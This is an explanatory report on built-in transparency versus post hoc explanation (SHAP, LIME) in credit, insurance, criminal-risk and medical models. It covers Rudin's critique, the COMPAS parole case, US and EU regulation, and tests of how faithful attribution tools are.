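# Built-in transparency versus after-the-fact explanation for catching failures in high-stakes models

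## What separates a model built to be transparent from one explained afterwards?

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, make a claim, fall ill or reoffend. A developer fits such a model to past cases, and the fitted model then turns facts about a new person into a score. A model has built-in transparency when people can read how it gets from the facts to the score, because the steps are few and each has a plain meaning. Other models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs in so many ways that nobody can follow the steps. For these, a developer can run a second method after training to produce a post hoc explanation, which is an account of how the model reached its output. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft software package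 organised around this division into "glassbox" models and techniques for explaining existing "blackbox" systems.

### A scorecard and an opaque model of the same data

Suppose a lender knows three facts about each applicant and awards points for them as follows. The figures are invented, but the form is familiar. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the US credit-scoring company FICO sorts inputs such as late payments into bands and gives interpretability as a reason for its choice of model.

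| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 40; one or two: 15; three or more: 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30%: 30; 30% to 70%: 20; over 70%: 0 |
| Average age of accounts | under 2 years: 0; 2 to 7 years: 15; over 7 years: 30 |

The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. An applicant with one late payment, half the credit limit in use and accounts that average eight years old gets 15 + 20 + 30 = 65 points and passes. If a clerk had mistakenly typed three late payments instead of one, the total would be 50 and the lender would refuse. Anyone with the points table could trace the missing 15 points to the late-payment entry.

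A scorecard is a coarse case of an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3)$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the inputs, $E[y]$ is the expected outcome (for a lender, the probability of default) and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The link function $g$ converts the probability to a scale on which effects can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. Each $f_j$ depends on only one input, so a person can draw it on a chart; in the scorecard, each curve is a staircase with three steps. Some additive models also include a few pairwise terms, such as $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, each of which needs a two-dimensional chart. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting the time until an event, counts a model as glass-box if a set of simple plots describes it completely.

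Newer additive models learn finely detailed curves from the data. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a common type, fits a very small decision tree to one input, leaves the remaining error for the next input, and cycles through the inputs for up to ten thousand iterations, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). A developer can add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing any score, so developers usually shift each curve until its average over the population is zero, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains. This makes the charts easier to read because, in a model that predicts risk, a height above zero then means that the input raises the person's risk above the average.

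A reader with the charts can see which inputs affect the score, whether each pushes risk in a sensible direction, where a curve jumps or reverses, and how far a given applicant is from approval. The reader can also recompute any score. But they have to look outside the model to check whether the clerk typed the right number, or whether default within a year, for example, is the right thing to predict.

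Now suppose the lender trains several hundred decision trees on the same three inputs, each tree correcting the errors of those before it. For the same applicant, this model returns a 22% chance of default, against an average of 10%. Nobody can trace that figure through the trees, so the lender attaches a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of one output: 9 percentage points for the late payment, 5 for the credit in use, and minus 2 for the age of the accounts. The shares add up to the gap between 10 and 22, and the result looks much like a scorecard. But the 9 points apply only to this applicant. Someone else with one late payment might get 3, because the trees can treat a late payment differently depending on the other inputs. The lender could also delete the attribution without changing any decisions, whereas the scorecard's points determine its decisions.

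Two methods produce most such attributions. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, samples inputs near the case being explained and fits a small linear model to the opaque model's outputs for them. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The rule has a unique answer only after someone has decided how to value the model's output when some inputs are missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this choice consequential.

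LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. It is still a post hoc method, since researchers apply it to a network already trained for another purpose, and their explanation can be wrong. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) instead put it in a separate category because it tries to recover the procedure a network has learned, often by disabling a component and measuring what changes. They admit that the categories overlap.

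Every post hoc method raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Kadem and Zheng stress that this is independent of plausibility, the degree to which an explanation fits human intuition. Most loan officers will find an attribution to late payments reasonable, whether or not the model relied on them.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

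In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, builds a general argument on this problem. She treats an explanation as a second model that should reproduce most of the behaviour of the first. Lundberg and Lee take the same view and call theirs the "explanation model". If the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the opaque original. So a readable explanation of an opaque model must differ from it somewhere, and wherever it differs, it is wrong about the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation in the others.

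A model built to explain another can match its outputs without matching its reasons. Suppose the original model predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in US data, so the second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. The explanation would then be based on a factor that the original model never used.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts and parole boards use to rate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, plotted the scores against age and found a bent line, although the maker's published formula implied a straight one. If a linear model gets the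 effect of age wrong, the error can appear as an effect of race. When they subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, adding race did not improve the predictions. Their reconstruction is itself a post hoc account, made without access to the actual formula, and they present its conclusion about race as a hypothesis. The maker, Northpointe, replied that its published equation was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this reply as close to a concession.

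Rudin also objects that explaining a model afterwards leaves anyone who suspects a fault with two models to troubleshoot, the original and the explanation. And if a judge knows something the original model leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge in the case of COMPAS, the judge cannot tell how far to adjust the score without knowing how it was calculated. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand, partly because she claims these are usually just as accurate.

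The argument holds when an explanation stands in for the model, as when a lender tells an applicant why it refused her. It is weaker when the explanation only has to suggest what to investigate. A developer who sees an odd input at the top of many attributions can change that input, rerun the model and check whether the suspicion was right, so an explanation that is wrong one time in ten may still be useful. The 90% figure also fits some methods better than others. SHAP's shares always add up exactly to the model's output, so the objection to SHAP has to be that it divides that output misleadingly among the inputs.

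Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's objections but points out that Rudin wrote when an organisation could still choose between a readable model and a black box. Leonelli argues that this choice no longer exists in many domains, because no decision tree can do what a language model does.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Two years before Rudin, Lipton had questioned whether the models people call readable really are. He separates three meanings of transparency. The first is that a person can work through the whole model, from inputs to prediction, in a reasonable time. The second is that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third is that the training procedure is understood well enough to prove, for example, that it settles on a single solution.

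The three-input scorecard meets every criterion. If it had two thousand inputs, the formula would be the same, but no one could hold the model in mind. If "late payments" were replaced with a ratio of transformed averages, the individual points would lose their meaning too. Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short linear model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

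Rudin concedes much of this. She offers no all-purpose definition of interpretability, describes it as a spectrum, and favours models with few terms because people can handle only about seven items at once. The form of a model therefore guarantees little, and the test is whether a particular reader could find a particular fault in it.

### Seven ways for a model to fail

Many faults come to light without any view inside. Outcome testing, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, needs only the two sets of records. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to the cases where that comparison leaves out something people care about. The failures that matter in high-stakes use differ in how far it reaches them:

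- A wrong input for one person. The model works as designed, on a false record.
- An implausible learned effect, such as a credit curve on which risk falls after the third late payment.
- A shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. Test data from the same source usually contain the same pattern, so the model scores well.
- A wrong prediction target. Models of reoffending generally predict arrest, which depends on where the police are as well as on who commits crimes.
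- An unfair disparity, where refusals or mistakes fall more heavily on one group. Lipton warns that accuracy offers little assurance here, and neither does AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).
- Decay as conditions change. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no likelier to repay, and the input loses value as more of them do it.
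- Harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, for instance when a language model meets one particular phrase. Unless the testers happen to include the phrase, they will see nothing.

### The wrong answer to question 19

Glenn Rodríguez had served 26 years in New York State for his part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to, described in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) how he found the reason. The official who filled in his assessment had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues.

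Rodríguez could see the answer but not how much it counted toward his score, since Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. He worked it out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man had that answer changed from "yes" to "no" on reassessment, and his score dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. The official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but no new score followed. In January 2017 he went before the parole board with his old score and won parole anyway. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), Wexler argued that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine the scoring.

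Rudin and colleagues conclude from Rodríguez's case that a person needs to see the formula as well as the inputs. The case is weaker evidence against complex models, because COMPAS is, by Northpointe's own account, a logistic regression on a few transformed variables. It was opaque because it was secret, and publishing the formula would have fixed that. A right to have the score recalculated with question 19 corrected would have helped Rodríguez just as much, without any explanation.

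A longer questionnaire makes such errors more likely. Rudin estimates that if 1% of answers are mistyped, over half of all forms with more than 130 answers contain a mistake; for 130 independent answers, the figure is about 73%. But most of those answers are not used in the risk score. *Official Response to Science Advances*, published by equivant (Northpointe's newer trading name), puts the number of risk inputs at six, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 questionnaire items. With 26 items, the same error rate would affect about 23% of scores.

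Short public scores can also be wrong. According to ABC7 News, a nine-question release assessment in San Francisco in 2017 recorded that a man arrested on firearms charges had never served a sentence. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reported that he had spent three months in jail, and that the judge followed the score's recommendation and released him. Five days later he became one of two suspects in a killing. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all seen the assessment. A simple form makes a false answer easy to trace, but somebody still has to check it against the record. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS work, adds that scores only inform such decisions, so a public formula shows only part of what decides a case.

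### Who is looking

The person a model judges knows the facts of their own case best and is the most likely to spot a false entry, but sees no other cases and so can rarely detect a disparity or a shortcut. Model validators, who check a firm's models independently of the people who built them, are better placed to notice an implausible curve, a badly chosen target or a decline in accuracy over time. A regulator looks for unlawful inputs and unfair disparities, and can compare firms. The developer has the training data and can rerun the model at will, and so is well placed to search for shortcuts and rare behaviour. The developer can also use explanations that are too rough to give to an applicant.

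A model can be transparent to some of these people and opaque to others. Northpointe told Rudin and colleagues that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. The people the agencies score do not have that access, so Rodríguez, who knew that the answer to question 19 was false, had to learn the question's weight from other prisoners' forms.

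## What explanations did regulators of credit, insurance and medicine demand?

Regulators of credit, insurance and medicine have mostly told firms whom to inform and let them choose the model. An American lender must give a refused applicant the main reasons. A large bank is supposed to have experts examine its models, and an insurer must be able to answer questions from its state's insurance department. Medical software can be exempt from federal device regulation if doctors can check the basis of its advice. Hardly any of these rules prevents firms from using an opaque model. US consumer regulators made the clearest official statement that one of them could do so in 2022, and it remained in effect for about three years.

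### Reasons for a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the US Congress passed in 1974 and broadened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender must answer a complete application within 30 days. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. It must send the same notice when it closes a customer's account or turns down a request for a higher credit limit.

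The official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for the rule, says in *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would puzzle her. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB doubts that more than four would help.

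The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. The choice can matter even for a model that anyone can read. The example here uses the invented scorecard from the previous section, with its pass mark of 60, and invented averages. The applicant has one late payment, half the credit limit in use and accounts less than two years old.

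| | Late payments | Credit in use | Age of accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 15 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Average of those who just passed | 20 | 25 | 16 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 18 | 15 | 65 |

The applicant falls furthest behind those who barely passed on the age of the accounts, by 16 points. Late payments become the largest gap, at 17 points, when the comparison is with all applicants. A lender could lawfully give either reason first, and neither would misdescribe the scorecard. "The principal reason" therefore depends partly on the choice of comparison group, much as a SHAP attribution depends on its baseline.

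An opaque model does not assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one has to produce something equivalent, usually by running a feature attribution and reporting the inputs that counted most against the applicant. The commentary requires no single method and accepts any whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. It does not explain how a lender would show this similarity for a model that gives no factor scores.

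### Two circulars on complex algorithms, and their withdrawal

In May 2022, the CFPB told enforcement agencies in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that the law does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender also could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model.

The most relevant passage on post hoc explanation was an endnote, in which the CFPB observed that such explanations approximate the model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. This made something close to Rudin's objection a condition of compliance. A lender could use an opaque model with an explainer, but only if it could show that the explainer was right. The circular gave no procedure or acceptable error rate for showing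 this, so lenders had little guidance on when an attribution was good enough.

A second circular dealt with the wording of the notices. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender with an unusual model might be tempted to tick the closest one. The CFPB (2024) ruled this out in Circular 2023-03, which it released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register the following spring. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believed that the profession affected future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to identify, for example, the type of shop or goods.

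Specific reasons like these help catch faults because an applicant can notice that a reason is false or absurd only if it is specific. An applicant may not question "insufficient income", but can object if the lender names a profession they left ten years ago. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which the CFPB quoted in its 2022 circular, shows that Congress expected reasons to let applicants correct a lender's mistake when it had acted on misinformation. The next section examines whether applicants do so in practice when the reasons come from an opaque model.

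On 12 May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency gave general reasons: it would now issue only guidance that reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and firms had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law, and it said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

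The circulars never created duties of their own, so most of the requirements they described survive. Lenders still have to give principal reasons, those reasons still have to match the factors actually scored, and the regulation's own notes on the sample forms still forbid ticking the closest available box. The explicit warning that a lender must validate a post hoc explanation is gone, although it is hard to see how a lender could otherwise know that its reasons are accurate. The prospect of vigorous federal enforcement is also gone, since the CFPB announced that it would confine itself to what statute requires. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act. Two weeks after the withdrawal, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, updated an article that advises lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court.

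### Lending disparities after the effects test

The law on discriminatory results has changed far more than the law on notices. For almost fifty years, Regulation B included an "effects test". A lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful, even without proof that the lender intended the result, if it fell disproportionately on, say, one race or sex. The exception was a practice that met a legitimate business need the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

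The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued on 22 April 2026, removed the test. The agency argues that the statute has no language about effects and that the original regulation relied only on committee reports. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that Congress modelled the statute on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted such claims, and left the test alone each time it amended the Act. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and did not change the section on adverse action notices.

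Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington but did not ask for the rule to be suspended while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, NCLC).

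Losing the effects test probably matters more for catching faults than losing the circulars. The test gave lenders a legal reason to compare results across groups and to look for a model that did the same job with a smaller gap between groups. Both checks work on any model, transparent or not. Adverse action notices cannot replace them because each notice covers only one person.

Under the new wording, a neutral factor that stands in for race is unlawful only if the lender intentionally designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage people by race. A model can learn such a proxy from past data without anyone intending it. The rule may even discourage lenders from checking for proxies, because a lender that reads its additive model, finds a proxy and keeps it has created evidence about its intent that it could have avoided by using a black-box model and never examining it. The Federal Reserve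 warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in underwriting, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The NCLC points out that the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages, and some state laws allow them for other loans. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders to remind them of this. A national lender therefore still has reason to test for disparities, though the reason is weaker for car loans and credit cards than for mortgages.

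### What banks' own validators have to see

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model validation, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" by informed people with enough independence and standing to force changes. Validators were to assess whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what later happened. Banks were also to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked.

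On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced that guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the same three parts of validation, but makes more allowance for models that nobody can read. Evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while for others, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A validator faced with several hundred decision trees can therefore look at attributions instead of the trees, or skip explanation and check whether a second model gives similar answers.

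Benchmarking is a reasonable way to find some faults. If a simple additive model and a large tree ensemble disagree sharply about a group of applicants, someone should find out why. But two models trained on the same records can share a shortcut or a badly chosen target, so their agreement doesn't rule out those faults. SR 26-2 has no equivalent of the CFPB's former endnote about validating attributions.

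The new text on documentation is also less detailed. Under the 2011 guidance, documentation was supposed to let an outsider understand the model. The Federal Reserve now mentions continuity of operations, tracking of recommendations and help with repairs. The agencies still count complexity among the factors that raise a model's inherent risk, and they expect closer oversight of models that matter more to the business. A bank can keep an opaque model if it accepts the added risk and oversight.

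The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of machine learning remain within scope. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only for breaking the law or for unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. In its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

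State regulators have started to fill the federal gap by giving banks a clearer view of how examiners may assess AI, including generative systems, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, PYMNTS was reporting that the OCC was also giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

### Europe: an explanation instead of a formula

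In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria was unfavourable. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its result. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that a firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

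A firm does not need a transparent model to meet this standard, and having one is not enough. A firm with a readable scorecard does not meet it by sending the points table to someone who cannot interpret it. A firm with an opaque model can change one input, run the model again and report the new result without knowing how the model works inside. This explanation is post hoc, but it can be exactly right about the change it describes, and a court with access to the model could verify it. It will not tell the customer the effect of changes the firm chose not to try.

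The Court also ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law cannot set a general rule denying access in such cases. Rodríguez had no comparable way to seek disclosure of the weight given to question 19.

An earlier ruling, from December 2023, held that when a lender draws strongly on a credit bureau's score, producing the score can itself count as the automated decision. The bureau, in that case Germany's SCHUFA, therefore cannot dismiss an applicant by saying that the lender made the decision. For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention when a lender assesses an applicant by automated processing, including a right to a clear explanation of the assessment.

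The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the developer. Its high-risk category covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness (except those that detect fraud), systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance, and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and properly use the output, and must design them so that a human can oversee them. The Act does not ban any type of model for being opaque, and it mentions interpretation tools as one aid to oversight, so an opaque model with an explainer could comply.

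Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a separate right to ask the bank or insurer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers the credit and insurance uses but not medical devices, so a patient cannot use it to ask a hospital about a diagnostic tool.

As adopted, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the credit and insurance duties and 2 August 2027 for those on medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Whether a European lender already owes these duties depends on that amendment, but the data protection ruling applies to the lender either way.

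### Insurers and their supervisors

American insurers that use credit data have their own duty to notify consumers. The CFPB explained in a footnote to the 2023 circular that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who acts against a person on the basis of a consumer report, including insurers. An insurer that used a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. Those factors explain the credit score but not how the insurer's own model used it.

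Most other US insurance rules on AI direct information to the regulator. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It applies only in states that issue it, and about half have. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, and regulators can ask to see how an insurer tested and validated a model. How strict the controls should be depends on several factors, including how well the insurer can explain outcomes to consumers. An insurer can therefore make up for poor explainability by strengthening other controls. Examiners in many states also review the pricing models that insurers file with them, which is a more direct check than anything in the bulletin.

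Colorado put more weight on results. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. Insurers must tell the state's insurance commissioner what data they use and how, and must maintain a system for checking whether that use discriminates. The state's governance regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and in October 2025 Colorado extended it to private car and health insurance. An insurer can comply with any form of model, but it must look for disparities. The repeal of the effects test made doing so less pressing for lenders.

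Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has taken a broader approach than its US counterparts. Its guideline E-23 on model risk, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. It defines models to include AI and machine learning, with no exemption for generative systems. The supervisor wants controls in proportion to each model's risk and does not prescribe a transparent design.

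### Medical software that a clinician can check

US medical law comes closest to rewarding transparency. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so its maker does not need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work from medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

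The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. A maker can meet the last condition with a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, along with the patient information used for the recommendation. This is less than built-in transparency, because a doctor who knows that a model was trained on 50,000 records and performed well in a trial still cannot trace how it reached its advice for a particular patient. But the doctor can compare the advice with the patient's notes and the published evidence, and disagree with it.

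Clinicians need time to review the basis for a software recommendation, so the FDA does not extend the exemption from device regulation to software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm for a patient who is about to deteriorate. The 2026 revision relaxed the agency's position on software that offers only one recommendation. If only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it.

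Software that fails the test can still be sold, but its maker has to treat it as a device, which for many products means showing the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. An opaque program that reads chest X-rays takes this route, and would have to even if its reasoning were readable, because the exemption doesn't cover image analysis. The law therefore requires a reviewable basis unless a regulator will examine the product first, in which case it accepts test results.

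## How far can explanations of an opaque credit model be trusted?

When a lender takes its reasons for a refusal from a feature attribution, the applicant cannot check whether the listed inputs drove the decision. Researchers have studied whether such attributions can be trusted, using tests on real credit records and mathematical proofs. Both are easier to follow with an understanding of how SHAP, the most common attribution method, calculates its numbers.

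### How SHAP divides a score

The Shapley value treats the inputs as players who join a team one at a time. In any given order, an input gets credit for the change in the model's output when it joins, and its final share is the average over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the share of input $j$ for a person $x$ as

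$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

$d$ is the number of inputs, and $J$ is a set of inputs already added. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before $j$. $v(J,x)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $J$ take this person's values and the rest take values from other people's records.

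Suppose an invented model has two yes-or-no inputs and gives these chances of default:

| | Low credit use | High credit use |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 4% | 14% |
| Late payments | 8% | 30% |

The lender refuses anyone above 15%, so it refuses an applicant with both late payments and high credit use. Late payments add 4 percentage points when credit use is low and 16 when it is high, so the two inputs interact.

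The gap between this applicant and someone with neither problem is 26 points. If late payments are counted first, they add 4 points and credit use then adds 22. If credit use is counted first, it adds 10 and late payments then add 16. The averages are 10 points for late payments and 16 for credit use, which add up to the gap. Twelve of the 26 points arise only from the combination, and the formula gives half of them to each input. The applicant cannot tell from the two shares that the combination mattered, because a model that simply added 10 points for late payments and 16 for credit use would produce the same explanation.

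Real models contain many such combinations. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from the US research nonprofit FinRegLab, gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. Telling an applicant about this combination could backfire, because she might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

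### One refusal, several sets of reasons

The shares also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose 70% of all applicants have neither high credit use nor late payments, 10% have only high credit use, 10% have only late payments, and 10% have both. The applicants who barely passed are those with only high credit use.

| Comparison | Late payments | Credit use | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
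| Someone with neither problem (4%) | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Average of all applicants (8%) | 8.6 | 13.4 | 22 |
| Those who just passed (14%) | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Credit use is the main reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it is not a reason when the comparison is with those who just passed. US guidance accepts either comparison, as it does for a scorecard. But in a scorecard, each input's share depends only on the comparison group's value for that input. In the opaque model, the share for late payments rises from 10 to 16 between the first and third rows, although only the comparison person's credit use changes.

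Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a lender's file lists late payments on credit cards and late payments on all accounts, and the two entries always match among real applicants. The model uses only the first. For an applicant whose risk is 20 points above average, the version of SHAP in the formula above gives all 20 points to card payments. Another version fills in missing inputs only with values that occur alongside the known ones. It gives 10 points to each entry, because each can be inferred from the other. A lender using this version could tell the applicant that it refused her partly because of late payments on all accounts, an entry the model never used.

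The first version avoids that mistake by scoring people who cannot exist, such as someone who is late on cards but has no late payments overall, but this is also a weakness. Günther and colleagues prove, for a simple class of models with two inputs that always match, that a developer can change the SHAP values by altering the model's outputs for these impossible people, without changing the prediction for any real person.

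### Nine tools and 3,000 refusals

FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, then both at Stanford's business school, to test how well such tools work on real credit records. Seven vendors took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source tools themselves. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, which the researchers updated in July 2023.

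The team trained four models on the credit records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs and had AUCs of 0.820 and 0.802, respectively. A large collection of decision trees built with XGBoost and a bigger neural network each used all 652 inputs and had AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860, respectively. Four vendors contributed their own models.

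The test of refusal reasons used 3,000 people for whom the XGBoost model estimated a chance of default above 10%. Each tool had to name four inputs that counted against each person. Five vendors supplied reasons, and the researchers added two open-source versions of SHAP and two of LIME, for a total of nine sets.

Nobody knew the model's true reasons for a refusal, so the researchers checked the explanations' faithfulness (which they called "fidelity") indirectly. They looked for another applicant who matched the refused person on the four inputs named in the explanation. If the model would approve that applicant, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. They also improved the four inputs, reran the model and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they did the same with four inputs picked at random.

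| Model | Source of the four inputs | Matches approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP, by direction | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| | Random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |
| The two complex models | SHAP, by direction | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| | Random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

"By direction" means that the tool picked the four inputs that raised the risk most. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. A one-line difference in code can be enough to make the reasons worse. On the complex models, the worst SHAP tool had 24% of its matches approved.

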